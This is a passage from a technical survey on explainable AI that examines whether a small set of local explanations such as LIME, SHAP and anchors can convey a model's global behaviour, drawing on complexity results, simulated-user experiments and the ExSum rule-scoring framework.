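As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP weights. They prove that if a feature's average absolute weight on the shuffled data is small, discarding the feature has little effect on the predictions. These averages could give submodular pick better feature importances. The shuffled rows would be poor examples to show people, because they may combine unrealistic values, such as an age of six and a mortgage.

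A feature can also have a large weight without being related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME and SHAP among the methods that give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model cancel out noise. Suppose a model subtracts a measurement of background noise from a contaminated sensor reading. The weight correctly shows that the model uses the noise measurement, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that background noise is associated with the outcome.

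### Computing a global answer directly

Instead of inferring a model's global behavior from local explanations, someone could try to compute a global explanation directly. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows that whether this is harder depends on the model. The paper studies sufficient sets of features. A set is locally sufficient if keeping those features at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. This condition is similar to an anchor but stricter, because it allows no exceptions. A set is globally sufficient if it is locally sufficient for every possible input.

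In the table, P means that computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. No known method solves every NP-complete or coNP-complete problem that fast. Computer scientists widely believe that problems complete for Σ₂ᴾ or Π₂ᴾ are harder still. A feature is redundant if no minimal sufficient set contains it, and necessary if every such set does.

| Task | Trees, local | Trees, global | Linear, local | Linear, global | Neural, local | Neural, global |
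|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a set is sufficient | P | P | P | coNP | coNP | coNP |
| Find a smallest sufficient set | NP | P | P | coNP | Σ₂ᴾ | coNP |
| Check that a feature is redundant | coNP | P | coNP | coNP | Π₂ᴾ | coNP |
| Check that a feature is necessary | P | P | P | P | P | coNP |

For linear models, finding a smallest sufficient set for a single input is easy, because each feature's contribution follows directly from its weight and value. A global set has to work for every combination of values, which is much harder to check. For trees and neural networks, the global set is easier to find. A single input can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets, but a model has only one minimal global set, so removing unnecessary features one at a time reaches it in any order. For neural networks, this still requires running a verification program once per feature, and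 each run may be slow.

Bassan and colleagues also prove an exact rule for inferring a global fact from local ones. A local contrastive set is a group of features whose change can flip the prediction for some input. The smallest globally sufficient set is the smallest set that includes at least one feature from every local contrastive set. In their example, the contrastive sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, and the answer is {2, 4}. The rule works only with the complete list, since a reader who had seen only the first two sets would conclude that feature 2 is enough.

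These results are for yes-or-no features, although many of them carry over to numeric features. They also describe the hardest cases, which real models may not resemble. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, a 2025 analysis, addresses this second limit by looking for restricted cases, such as those with small explanations, in which generally intractable problems can be solved efficiently.

A bigger drawback is that global sufficiency allows no exceptions, so the set often includes nearly every feature. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore relax the definition. They score a set of features *S* by the probability that two inputs get the same prediction if they agree on *S*:

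$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\Pr_{z}\big(f(z)=f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big)\big]$$

In the five-review example, two reviews are positive and three are negative, so two reviews drawn at random have the same label 52% of the time. If the second review must match the first on whether it contains "boring", the figure rises to 73%. If it must match on "great", the figure is 100%, because both positive reviews contain the word and no negative one does. Yet submodular pick ranks "boring" as the most important word.

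Adding a feature to *S* never lowers this score, so for any model and a fixed dataset, an algorithm can quickly find a set that reaches a chosen score but would fall below it if any feature were removed. The corresponding local problem is NP-hard for neural networks. If the features are also independent, greedy search finds a set whose size is within a limited factor of the smallest. The mathematics is similar to that of submodular pick, but this guarantee is about the model's predictions rather than which words a reader has seen.

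The guarantee still applies only to the dataset. None of the five reviews contains both "great" and "boring", so the score of 100% for "great" does not show how the network treats a review that does. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, warn that when there are many features, a dataset covers a negligible part of the possible inputs and can hide interactions. Greedy search can also miss interactions. If a model's output depends on whether exactly one of two words is present, the pair determines the output but each word may be useless on its own, so adding one word at a time gives no reason to choose either.

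Their algorithm avoids both problems by choosing its own inputs and submitting them to the model. With high probability, it finds a set of at most *k* features whose score is within ε of the best possible. On neural networks it found the best set more often than a greedy method did, especially for larger *k*. But its running time depends on $(ck/\varepsilon)^k$, where *c* is the largest number of values a feature can take. For a set of five yes-or-no features and an ε of 0.1, this term is ten billion. Koriche and Bounia also assume that features are independent and that every combination can occur, which is plainly untrue of the words in a review.

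### Whether simple models need only a few explanations

Many of these constructions use models that change abruptly or behave oddly where there are no data. If a real network is smooth, or consists of a few nearly linear pieces, a few explanations may be enough.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this reply precise. It starts with all the models that someone considers possible and keeps those that give the observed prediction for an input. An explanation is informative if the models that also have that explanation are, as a class, less able to fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but becomes informative if the model's steepness and the rate at which its slope changes are limited. SHAP weights and anchors are uninformative for decision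 trees of unlimited depth but can be informative for shallow ones.

A limit on how fast the slope changes also shows how far an explanation reaches. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, a linear explanation that is exact at one input is wrong by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\beta r^2$$

at distance *r*. When β is 1, the error is at most 0.02 at a distance of 0.2, but it may be as large as 0.5 at a distance of 1.

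One accurate explanation is therefore easy to produce for a smooth model, but covering all possible inputs may be hard. If each explanation holds over half the range of every feature, covering ten features takes 1,024 explanations, and covering twenty takes more than a million. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves more generally that the complexity a global explanation needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while that of a local one grows only logarithmically as the model becomes steeper or the permitted error smaller.

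Real data usually occupy a small part of the possible inputs, so a small set of explanations may be enough despite the exponential growth. That is probably why about five local models were often enough in Seppäläinen and colleagues' tests, although a program matched each input to its model in those tests.

A few local explanations would help more if the model had a small number of linear pieces and the chosen set included an explanation for each. Ten random inputs have a 60% chance of missing a piece that contains 5% of the data, and a reader who has seen all the pieces still needs to know where each one ends. Piecewise linearity alone is not much help, since every ReLU network has it, and Bilodeau and colleagues use this property to show that ReLU networks meet their assumption. Limiting the steepness of the pieces does not solve the problem for SHAP either.

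Explanations can also fail on a model that looks simple. Günther and colleagues describe functions that stay very close to a straight line but have tiny, steep ripples, so the gradient at a point reflects the ripple and not the line. LIME should do better if its altered copies spread over many ripples, since its fit would average them out. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that weights for single features can fail on very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, whereas weights for whole groups can succeed. For the film reviews, that would mean giving one weight to "not great" instead of separate weights to "not" and "great".

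Günther and colleagues suggest that developers publish, along with the explanation, either a limit on the model's complexity or a radius within which the explanation changes only slowly. Such a radius makes gradients informative even for models whose slope could otherwise change abruptly, as long as the model's steepness has a known limit. Ten explanations are not enough to determine that radius, so someone with access to the model has to establish it from the architecture or by testing many nearby inputs.

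## Experiments with simulated users

A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person reading explanations. It applies a fixed rule, such as "distrust any prediction that depends on a word on this list" or "add up the weights and predict *positive* if the total exceeds 0.5". Running such a program takes few resources, and fatigue and forgetting don't affect the results.

Simulated users also make results easier to interpret because they apply the same rule in every run, so differences between readers can't affect the inferences drawn from an explanation. If one set of explanations leads to better answers than another, the cause must be the explanations or their selection. The models come from ordinary training, so these experiments can also show how a few explanations perform outside the worst cases studied in theory.

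### Choosing between two classifiers

Before testing submodular pick, Ribeiro and colleagues ran two simulated tests of LIME's explanations. For the first, they trained simple classifiers on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words. They could see which words mattered, and LIME's explanations included over 90% of those words on average.

In the second test, they labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if it changed when they removed those features from the review. The simulated user had to guess which predictions were untrustworthy from the explanation alone, by dropping the same features from LIME's linear model and checking whether that model's prediction changed. LIME scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 across four kinds of classifier. A rival method, which fits one smooth approximation to the whole classifier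 and uses its gradient at each input, scored between 82 and 94.

In the selection experiment, the simulated user had to choose the better of two classifiers. Each dataset had 2,000 reviews, with 1,280 for training, 320 for validation and 400 for testing. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% of those in the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of the reviews in each class. A classifier that relied on these features would therefore look good in validation and do worse on the test.

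They then trained pairs of random forests, each made of 30 decision trees, until the two validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other and the test accuracies were at least 5% apart. One review is 0.3% of the validation set, so both forests in a pair must have classified the same number of validation reviews correctly, and validation accuracy could not be used to tell which was better.

For each forest, the simulated user received *B* explanations from the validation set and marked every artificial feature that appeared in them. It then counted the predictions in the whole validation set that depended on marked features and chose the forest with fewer such predictions.

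Across 800 runs, simulated users chose the better forest most often when they saw LIME explanations selected by submodular pick. With LIME, submodular pick had a large advantage over random pick when users saw only a few explanations. With the gradient-based method, users did only slightly better than guessing however the explanations were selected, so good selection did not make up for explanations that were unsuited to the task.

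Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the advantage with few explanations. If the two classes are the same size, an artificial feature occurs in 15% of the validation reviews. LIME can only give weight to features that a review contains, so the chance that *n* randomly chosen explanations show a particular artificial feature is at most

$$1 - 0.85^n$$

For five explanations this is 56%, so a user with random pick sees at most 5.6 of the ten features on average. For twenty it is 96%, which leaves submodular pick little room to improve on random pick. Submodular pick has an advantage when there are few explanations because showing the same feature twice adds nothing to the coverage it maximizes.

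The experiment therefore supports the limited claim that submodular pick exposes important features sooner than random pick. This is unsurprising, because the algorithm maximises something close to that. Both classifiers were random forests, so the result is not direct evidence about neural networks.

The simulated user had two advantages over a person. One was a list of the ten artificial features. A person has to judge whether each word is a sound clue or an accident of the data, which is easy for "Posting" in a debate about atheism but harder for a director's name in a film review. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study of people predicting an AI's decisions, points out that an incorrect explanation can give someone a coherent understanding of the wrong feature, a mistake that a program with a list of the bad features cannot make.

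The program also had the advantage of counting over all 320 validation reviews. A person who has read six explanations can't do this and has to guess how often a suspicious word matters elsewhere. People get from local explanations to a global belief by making that guess, and the experiment replaced it with an exhaustive calculation. The program didn't need the chosen explanations for its count, since it could have marked all ten features from the start. Selection mattered only because the rule required the program to see a feature in an explanation before marking it.

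### Applying one explanation to other inputs

Predicting a model's outputs on new inputs is a more direct test of how widely an explanation applies. Ribeiro and colleagues ran this test in *Anchors* on three tabular datasets: census data for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, records of released prisoners for predicting rearrest, and loans for predicting default or late payment. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted decision trees, and a neural network with two layers of 50 units. They explained the model's prediction for each validation record, and a simulated user applied each explanation by itself to the entire test set.

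The anchor user predicted the same output for every record that met the anchor's conditions and made no prediction for the rest. Since LIME's weights come with no such conditions, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated two kinds of LIME user: a naive one that applied every explanation to every record, and a cautious one that predicted only when the linear explanation gave a probability above a threshold.

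The researchers used the test set to choose the cautious user's threshold, so that its predictions were correct as often as the anchor user's. Precision in the table is the share of a user's predictions that matched the model, and reach is the share of test records for which the user made a prediction. Both are averages over single explanations.

| Data | Model | Precision, anchor | Precision, naive LIME | Reach, anchor | Reach, cautious LIME |
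|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Income | Boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Income | Neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest | Logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest | Boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Rearrest | Neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans | Logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
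| Loans | Boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Loans | Neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The naive user, who trusted a single LIME explanation everywhere, was right between 65.7% and 81.0% of the time, compared with 93.4% to 99.7% for the anchor user. A coin toss would have been right half the time, so the LIME explanation contains some information about the rest of the data, but the naive user was still wrong about a fifth to a third of the time.

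The two precision columns cover very different numbers of predictions, because the naive user answered for every record and the anchor user for between 1.1% and 28.6% of them. The last two columns are a fairer comparison, and neither method is clearly better in them. At equal precision, LIME covered more records in five of the nine cases and anchors in four. LIME's weights can therefore be as useful as rules to someone who knows when to rely on them. But the right threshold varied from 67% to 91% and often differed widely between models on the same dataset, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that a real user could not find it.

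On all three datasets, the neural network had the lowest naive precision and the narrowest anchors. Three small networks are not much evidence, but they suggest that local explanations generalize less well for neural networks, the kind of model that most needs explaining.

Ribeiro and colleagues then let the simulated user combine several explanations of the boosted trees. On the rearrest data, one anchor reached 4.8% of the records on average, but ten anchors picked for instance coverage reached about half. The contrast exaggerates the benefit of selection because it compares ten anchors with one. If a random anchor reaches 4.8% of the records on average, ten random anchors can be expected to reach at most

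$$1 - (1 - 0.048)^{10} \approx 39\%$$

They will reach fewer records if some records satisfy many anchors while others satisfy few. Selection therefore added at least about 11 percentage points, and the rest of the gain could have come from having more anchors. Even then, the user could make no prediction for half the records.

Ribeiro and colleagues report similar results for the other models but give no figures. For the neural network on the rearrest data, one anchor covered 1.1% of the records, so by the same formula ten random anchors would cover at most about 10% on average.

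The anchor user is the most realistic of these programs, because a person can also check whether a record meets a rule's conditions. But the experiment assumes that readers, like the program, make no guess when no rule applies, whereas a person may extend a rule about married men to married women.

### Five local models in place of 500

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce more broadly, on twelve datasets. Their method treats each local explanation as a small predictive model. The models they explained were neural networks for four of the datasets: life expectancy by country, properties of small molecules, income, and telescope signals. The models for the other datasets included random forests and boosted trees. For each dataset, they typically generated 500 local explanations, chose a few, and used those to predict the model's outputs on unseen data.

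Each new input gets the local model that best fits the most similar training input. Test error is the average distance between the resulting predictions and the real model's outputs.

As few as five local models often matched or beat the full 500, and adding more brought little improvement. The smaller set could beat the full one, probably because many of the 500 fit peculiarities of one small neighbourhood, whereas a local model has to work for many inputs to be among the five.

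All three of ExplainReduce's objectives did better than random choice. The two that take average error into account had lower test error than the one that only maximises instance coverage. This makes sense, because instance coverage doesn't measure how far errors exceed the tolerance.

Seppäläinen and colleagues also found that not every input needs to be explained first. Test error soon stopped falling as they added explanations to choose from, and a random sample of 500 was enough. A more thorough search for the best five would not have helped much either. In a trial with 100 LIME explanations, the greedy algorithm's error on the training data averaged between 1.25 and 2.08 times the lowest possible, depending on the dataset, but the difference largely disappeared on test data.

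In one case study, they generated data in four clusters, each with its own linear rule, and the chosen local models closely matched the four rules. In another, they explained a random forest that separates particle jets produced by quarks from those produced by gluons. The weights of the four chosen models agreed with particle physics, for instance in treating wider jets as more gluon-like. People did read the explanations in this second study, but they already knew the theory and could recognise a sensible answer. Someone new to the subject might not have reached the same conclusions.

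### Where submodular pick and a single linear model stand

Seppäläinen and colleagues also compared ExplainReduce with submodular pick. On the income data, ExplainReduce matched or beat submodular pick in test error and in the share of training inputs covered, and they report the same pattern on the other datasets. Both methods took seconds. Two other methods for combining explanations, one that merges rules and one that uses integer programming, took hundreds or thousands of seconds on the income data.

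The comparison favours ExplainReduce because it optimises for low error and high instance coverage, while submodular pick optimises only for coverage of important features. The data were also tabular, and feature coverage hardly distinguishes explanations if most of them give weight to most columns. The result is good evidence against using feature coverage to choose stand-in models for tabular data, but weaker evidence about text, where each explanation shows only a few words out of thousands.

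An earlier comparison raises similar doubts about submodular pick on tabular data. In *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations*, Ahuja, Zame and van der Schaar (2018) explained a random forest that predicts Boston house prices from 13 attributes. They chose four inputs with each of three methods and measured the spread of each set by the average distance from an input to its nearest neighbour in the set. Their own method divides the data into regions with similar attributes and predictions, then takes the centre of each region.

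| Selection method | Spread of feature weights | Spread of predictions | Spread of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres of regions | 0.68 | 8.69 | 3.80 |
| Submodular pick | 0.63 | 4.38 | 3.20 |
| Random pick, average of ten runs | 0.60 | 3.87 | 3.75 |

Submodular pick, which is meant to produce varied explanations, gave feature weights only slightly more spread out than those from random pick. The inputs it chose were more alike in their attributes than randomly chosen ones. These results come from one small dataset, and spread is an imperfect measure of how well a set represents a model, because four highly unusual cases would score very highly. Ahuja and colleagues did not test whether the more varied set helped human or simulated users predict the forest's outputs.

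A more basic question is whether someone who wants to understand a model should read several local explanations at all. For the income network, Seppäläinen and colleagues fitted a single linear model to the whole dataset, and its test error was lower than that of even the full collection of local models. But it was within the error tolerance for only about 60% of the training inputs, while the local models covered more of them and had lower training error.

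The way the program matches inputs to local models probably explains this reversal. For a training input, it compares each chosen local model's prediction with the network's real output and uses the closest. For a test input, it uses the local model assigned to the most similar training input, and that model may fit the test input badly. A single global model avoids this problem because the program doesn't have to choose between models.

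The high coverage figures therefore show only that a suitable explanation exists somewhere in the set. A reader without the training records could not do even the imperfect matching that the program does on test data. On this dataset, the single linear model would have given a reader a lower average error.

### Language models as simulated users

Some newer experiments replace the fixed rule with a program that learns to use explanations or interprets them freely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes one such design, which trains a second model, with the same architecture as the original, to predict the original's outputs from each input and the top-ranked parts of its explanation. Each explanation method has its own second model, and the method whose model predicts best scores highest.

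This second model also receives an explanation for every test input, whereas a person who has read a handful of explanations has none for the next input. The score therefore reflects how much an explanation reveals about the prediction it explains, not what a reader could apply to other inputs.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested a design closer to a human reader's situation. A language model received a description of a classification task, some example texts with a classifier's predictions, and explanations. It then had to predict the classifier's output on new texts without explanations. The explanations were LIME weights, written justifications, or lists of concepts that the classifier appeared to use. The experiments covered six text datasets and four language models.

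Like Hase and Bansal, they used equal numbers of texts that the classifier got right and wrong. A language model that always gave the true label would therefore score 50%. Yet when the language model was given only the task description and class names, it scored above 70% on several datasets. Reaching 70% requires reproducing at least 40% of the classifier's errors, so the language model must often have made the same mistakes as the classifier without any information about it.

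Explanations added little to this. The gains were small for three of the four language models, and the pattern reversed for the fourth. One test was to tell apart biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method's main concept for dentists consisted of words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another method listed "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the class. Both methods had an average score of 71.2%.

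Poché and colleagues suspect that the language models mostly solved the classification task themselves. Consistent with this, explanations helped most on hard tasks, such as separating anger from annoyance. The explanations may have contained little useful information, so the results do not prove that the language models ignored them. Instructing the language model to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores.

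One countermeasure is to hide the class names, so that the language model has to predict "Class 0" or "Class 1" and work out from the examples what each means. Poché and colleagues show that this creates another shortcut. They invented a sham explanation that only names the predicted class, for instance by linking "Class 0" to "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it outscored every real concept-based method they tested.

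A language model acting as a simulated user has to interpret the explanations for itself, whereas the program that chose between random forests in the LIME experiment had a list of the bad features. The language model's weakness is that it can also answer without the explanations, which the LIME program could not do. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors in the test, using several language models, and always comparing real explanations with a sham one that leaks the label.

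Their experiments compare kinds of explanation, but the same design could compare selection methods. An experimenter would keep the language model and the explanation method fixed and vary only whether the examples were selected by submodular pick or at random. On easy tasks the difference would probably be too small to detect, since even adding or removing all the explanations changed few of the answers.

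## Scoring the beliefs that a few explanations suggest

When a simulated user answers wrongly, researchers cannot tell from its score which belief about the model was false. Zhou and colleagues built ExSum (short for "explanation summary") to score beliefs one at a time. A person writes a belief as a rule about attribution weights, and a program checks the rule against the explanations for a large collection of texts.

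A rule consists of a test that picks out the words it applies to and a range in which their weights should fall. The belief that a model ignores function words might become the rule that words like "the" and "of" have weights between −0.05 and 0.05. Both the test and the range can depend on context. For instance, a rule might apply only in long sentences, or require a sentence's first word to have a higher weight than all the others.

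### Coverage, validity and sharpness

ExSum defines its scores for a word drawn at random, by first picking a sentence and then picking one of its words. Write *U* for the word, *e(U)* for its weight and *b(U)* for the range that the rule gives it. Two of the scores are

$$\text{coverage} = \Pr[\text{the rule applies to } U]$$

$$\text{validity} = \Pr[e(U) \in b(U) \mid \text{the rule applies to } U]$$

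Coverage here means the share of words that a belief is about. "Rule coverage" is a safer name, because this differs from both feature coverage and instance coverage. Validity is the share of those words for which the belief is true. In the five-review example, someone who had read only R4 would believe that "not" raises the score. Its validity is 50%, because the belief is true in R4 and false in R2.

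A belief can also be valid because it is vague. If all weights lie between −1 and 1, a rule with that range is always right and tells the reader nothing. The third score, sharpness, penalises wide ranges:

$$\text{sharpness} = 1 - \Pr[e(U') \in b(U)]$$

Here *U′* is another random word, whether or not the rule applies to it. (The full definition ignores weights equal to that of *U*, so a rule isn't penalized for correctly predicting a very common value such as zero.) If a rule has a sharpness of 25%, its range contains the weights of 75% of all words, so a validity of 90% is only 15 points better than the same range would achieve on words picked at random.

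### What "memorable" suggests about other words

Zhou and colleagues applied ExSum to RoBERTa, a neural language model they had trained to classify sentences from film reviews with 95.6% accuracy. The word "memorable" had a SHAP weight of 0.48, which might suggest that more positive words have weights at least as high. The researchers turned this inference into a rule: any word with a more positive sentiment score in the dataset than "memorable" has a weight between 0.48 and 1.

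The rule covers 1.6% of the words in the data, including "flawless" and "charming", and has a validity of 3.1%. That is still more than ten times the rate for words in general, of which 0.2% reach 0.48. Very positive words are therefore more likely to have large weights, as the belief suggests, but the belief is wrong about almost every individual word.

Part of the reason is probably that SHAP divides a fixed total among the words of a sentence, so a word gets less when several others support the same prediction.

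A sensible reader might conclude only that positive words raise the score, not that they all reach 0.48. This looser belief, with a range of −0.01 to 1, has a much higher validity of 90.4%. But its sharpness is only 28.6%, meaning the same range fits 71.4% of all words, so it does little to distinguish positive words from others.

The belief that function words barely matter is also unreliable. A range of −0.05 to 0.05 for such words has a validity of 64%, so more than a third of them have non-negligible weights.

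### Coverage-based selection against random pick

Zhou and colleagues next tested whether a reader would do better with more explanations, and whether submodular pick would choose better ones than random pick. They selected 1, 10 or 30 explanations with each method, derived rules from them, and scored the rules on 1,910 evaluation sentences. For random pick, they repeated the procedure five times and averaged the results.

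They derived the rules by formula, in three ways meant to represent different kinds of reader. One kind starts with a belief and adjusts it. For positive words, this reader expects above-average sentiment to bring an above-average weight, and takes both averages from the positive words in the chosen explanations. For stop words, the reader starts with a range of −0.05 to 0.05 and averages it with the range observed. (The stop words here include pronouns and punctuation as well as words like "the".)

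Another kind of reader has no prior belief and fits a range to the observed weights of each group of words, excluding the top and bottom 5%. The last kind makes a separate rule for each word it has seen, with a margin of 0.03 on either side of the word's observed weights.

| Explanations | Belief | Validity, submodular pick | Validity, random pick | Sharpness, submodular pick | Sharpness, random pick |
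|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Positive words, prior belief | 61% | 71% | 61% | 52% |
| 10 | Positive words, fitted range | 78% | 75% | 34% | 32% |
| 10 | Stop words, prior belief | 47% | 56% | 63% | 56% |
| 10 | Stop words, fitted range | 72% | 84% | 38% | 25% |
| 10 | Word by word | 66% | 68% | 48% | 48% |
| 30 | Positive words, prior belief | 64% | 66% | 59% | 56% |
| 30 | Positive words, fitted range | 88% | 82% | 17% | 26% |
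| 30 | Stop words, prior belief | 50% | 57% | 60% | 55% |
| 30 | Stop words, fitted range | 82% | 86% | 29% | 24% |
| 30 | Word by word | 73% | 78% | 42% | 39% |

At both sizes, random pick led to more valid beliefs in four cases out of five. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between random runs. With ten explanations, submodular pick led by three points on the fitted range for positive words, but this means little because random pick's validity there had a standard deviation of nine points. Submodular pick trailed by 12 points on the fitted range for stop words, which is harder to dismiss because the standard deviation was three points.

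Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower validity to the under-representation of common words. A repeated word earns no credit, so the reader sees too few examples of "the" to learn how much its weight varies, and the fitted range for stop words is too narrow.

SHAP may have made this worse because, unlike LIME, it doesn't cap the number of words in an explanation. Long sentences therefore cover more words than short ones, so submodular pick probably favours them. Words tend to have smaller weights in long sentences, because the total is divided among more words. A reader of these sentences would underestimate how much influence a stop word can have in a short one.

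The advantage of submodular pick is variety. The word-by-word rules from ten of its explanations covered 49% of the words in the evaluation sentences, compared with 41% for random pick. With thirty explanations, the figures were 57% and 51%. But thirty explanations produced more than 500 rules, and similar words had very different ranges, so a person could hardly turn them into a general belief.

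Submodular pick also avoids the risk of an unlucky draw, which matters most when someone reads only one explanation. With one explanation, the fitted range for positive words had a validity of 63% under submodular pick and 45% under random pick, which had a standard deviation of 32 points. A randomly picked sentence may contain hardly any positive words.

The validity figures alone make random pick look better than it was. In eight of the table's ten rows, the method with the higher validity had the lower sharpness. With ten explanations, random pick's fitted range for stop words was right 84% of the time, but it would have been right for 75% of all words, a margin of nine points. Submodular pick's narrower range was right 72% of the time and would have been right for 62% of all words, a margin of ten points.

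Across the table, the two methods' margins never differ by more than five points, and neither method is consistently ahead. On this evidence, the two ways of choosing explanations led to about equally informative beliefs. However, the margin is not one of ExSum's scores, and it gives validity and sharpness equal weight. Someone who needs to rely on a belief may prefer one that is vague but usually true.

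Reading more explanations didn't help much by this standard either. On the fitted stop-word range, random pick had a margin of six points with one explanation, nine with ten and ten with thirty. Its validity rose from 73% with one explanation to 86% with thirty, mostly because the range became wider.

### Nine rules built by hand

As an alternative, Zhou and colleagues wrote a summary of the same model's explanations by hand. They worked from 300 sentences, separate from the 1,910 used for evaluation. An interface highlighted words that no rule covered and words whose weights fell outside the expected range, so they could add, split or merge rules. When two rules applied to the same word, the higher-ranked rule took precedence. Software then adjusted the ranges to bring each rule's validity to about 90%.

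The work took about three hours and produced nine rules. The table's last column is the share of all words whose weights would fall in the same range, which equals 100% minus sharpness.

| Words | Share of all words | Range of weights | Validity | Same range, any word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negations | 1.2% | −1 to 0.002 | 89.5% | 34.9% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | 3.2% | −1 to −0.06 | 91.6% | 16.5% |
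| Other strongly negative words | 1.2% | −1 to −0.01 | 89.9% | 28.6% |
| Strongly positive words | 5.1% | 0.01 to 1 | 91.9% | 60.0% |
| Names of people | 2.4% | −0.06 to 0.1 | 90.9% | 71.6% |
| Stop words | 47.5% | −0.07 to 0.12, on average | 90.8% | 76.5% |
| Words with no sentiment | 17.1% | −0.15 to 0.15 | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| Weakly positive words | 15.4% | −0.11 to 1 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Weakly negative words | 5.7% | −1 to 0.05 | 91.7% | 68.6% |

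On the 1,910 unseen sentences, the nine rules covered every word and had a validity of 89.4%. Their sharpness was 26.2%, so ranges this wide would have been right for about 74% of words by chance. The word-by-word rules from thirty random explanations had a slightly larger margin over chance, 17 points against nearly 16, but only on the half of the words they covered. The handmade summary has the advantages that a person can read it and that it covers all the words.

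The rules differ greatly in how much they reveal. The rule about strongly negative adjectives is both reliable and precise, since 91.6% of those adjectives have weights below −0.06, compared with 16.5% of all words. The rule about weakly positive words is right for 91.2% of them, but the same range covers 88.7% of all words, so someone who learned the rule would know almost nothing new about the model.

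The process also corrected beliefs that a few explanations had suggested. Early on, Zhou and colleagues saw positive weights on several names of actors and directors and wrote a rule that names raise the score. When they adjusted the range against all 300 sentences, they found that names mostly have small weights of either sign.

Another surprise was that stop words tend to have positive weights. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how SHAP hides words, because removing stop words makes a sentence ungrammatical and the network rates ungrammatical sentences more negatively. This pattern could mislead someone checking a model for gender bias. Zewe (2022), in *Unpacking black-box models*, describes testing whether male pronouns have positive weights and female pronouns negative ones, but pronouns are stop words, so a positive weight on "he" may reflect grammar alone. A safer test would compare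 "he" with "she" in similar sentences.

Negations had negative weights almost everywhere, whatever the sentiment of the word they modified. This doesn't show that the network misreads phrases like "not bad", because SHAP averages the effect of "not" over versions of the sentence with and without "bad". If "not" lowers the score when "bad" is absent and raises it when "bad" is present, its average weight can still be negative.

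Zhou and colleagues repeated the exercise using LIME instead of SHAP, on a BERT model trained to detect whether two questions mean the same thing. Eleven rules built from 500 pairs of questions had a validity of 90.0% and a sharpness of 29.1% on about 40,000 unseen pairs. One rule was that a word appearing in both questions should have a similar weight in each. For 90% validity, the two weights could differ by up to 0.07 when BERT classified the questions as different, and by up to 0.18 when it classified them as the same. A program that built a range around each word's average weight produced over 2,000 rules with about the same sharpness. These rules covered only 82.3% of the words in the unseen pairs and had a validity of 84.4%.

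The handmade summaries drew on at least ten times as many explanations as the largest set in the selection experiment, and Zhou and colleagues could check each rule as they wrote it. Their results therefore support testing beliefs against all the available explanations, but they don't show which few a person should read first.

### What these scores leave open

The three formulas for deriving beliefs are guesses about how people reason. No reader computes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the weights for "of". People might do worse than the formulas. They might also do better, because they can hold a cautious belief such as "usually positive, but it depends on the sentence". In his doctoral thesis, Zhou himself calls user studies the definitive standard for explanations (Zhou (2023), in *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models*).

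The comparison of selection methods is also narrow. It used one network, one dataset, one explanation method and, at each size, one set chosen by submodular pick. Running submodular pick on several random subsets of the sentences would have shown how much its results vary.

The evaluation sentences came from the same dataset as the sentences used to build the rules, so the validity of 89.4% may not carry over to other text, such as restaurant reviews. The checklist of common errors in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes claiming generality from a single data distribution.

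More fundamentally, validity measures agreement with the attribution weights, not with the model. If an explanation method gave every word a weight of zero, the rule "all weights are zero" would have perfect coverage and validity. It would also have perfect sharpness, because the definition excludes weights equal to the word's own. Zhou and colleagues mention such explanations as an extreme case that is easy to understand but completely wrong.

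In the thesis, Zhou gives three reasons for scoring beliefs about weights instead of predictions. Weights can express more kinds of behaviour, such as similar treatment of matching words in two questions, which has no simple equivalent in predictions. The approach also works with any model and any attribution method, whereas methods that learn logical rules for predictions are mostly limited to tabular data. Finally, people already use LIME and SHAP to analyse models, and ExSum makes that practice more rigorous. This last reason justifies checking the beliefs people form from weights, but it doesn't show that the weights are trustworthy.

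Scoring beliefs about predictions has its own difficulties, as a smaller experiment by Zhou and colleagues illustrates. They used a language model to rewrite film-review sentences and checked how RoBERTa's predictions changed. Replacing a name should make little difference, and the predicted probability moved by no more than 0.05 in 91.4% of cases. Negating a sentence should reverse the prediction, but this happened only 30.4% of the time.

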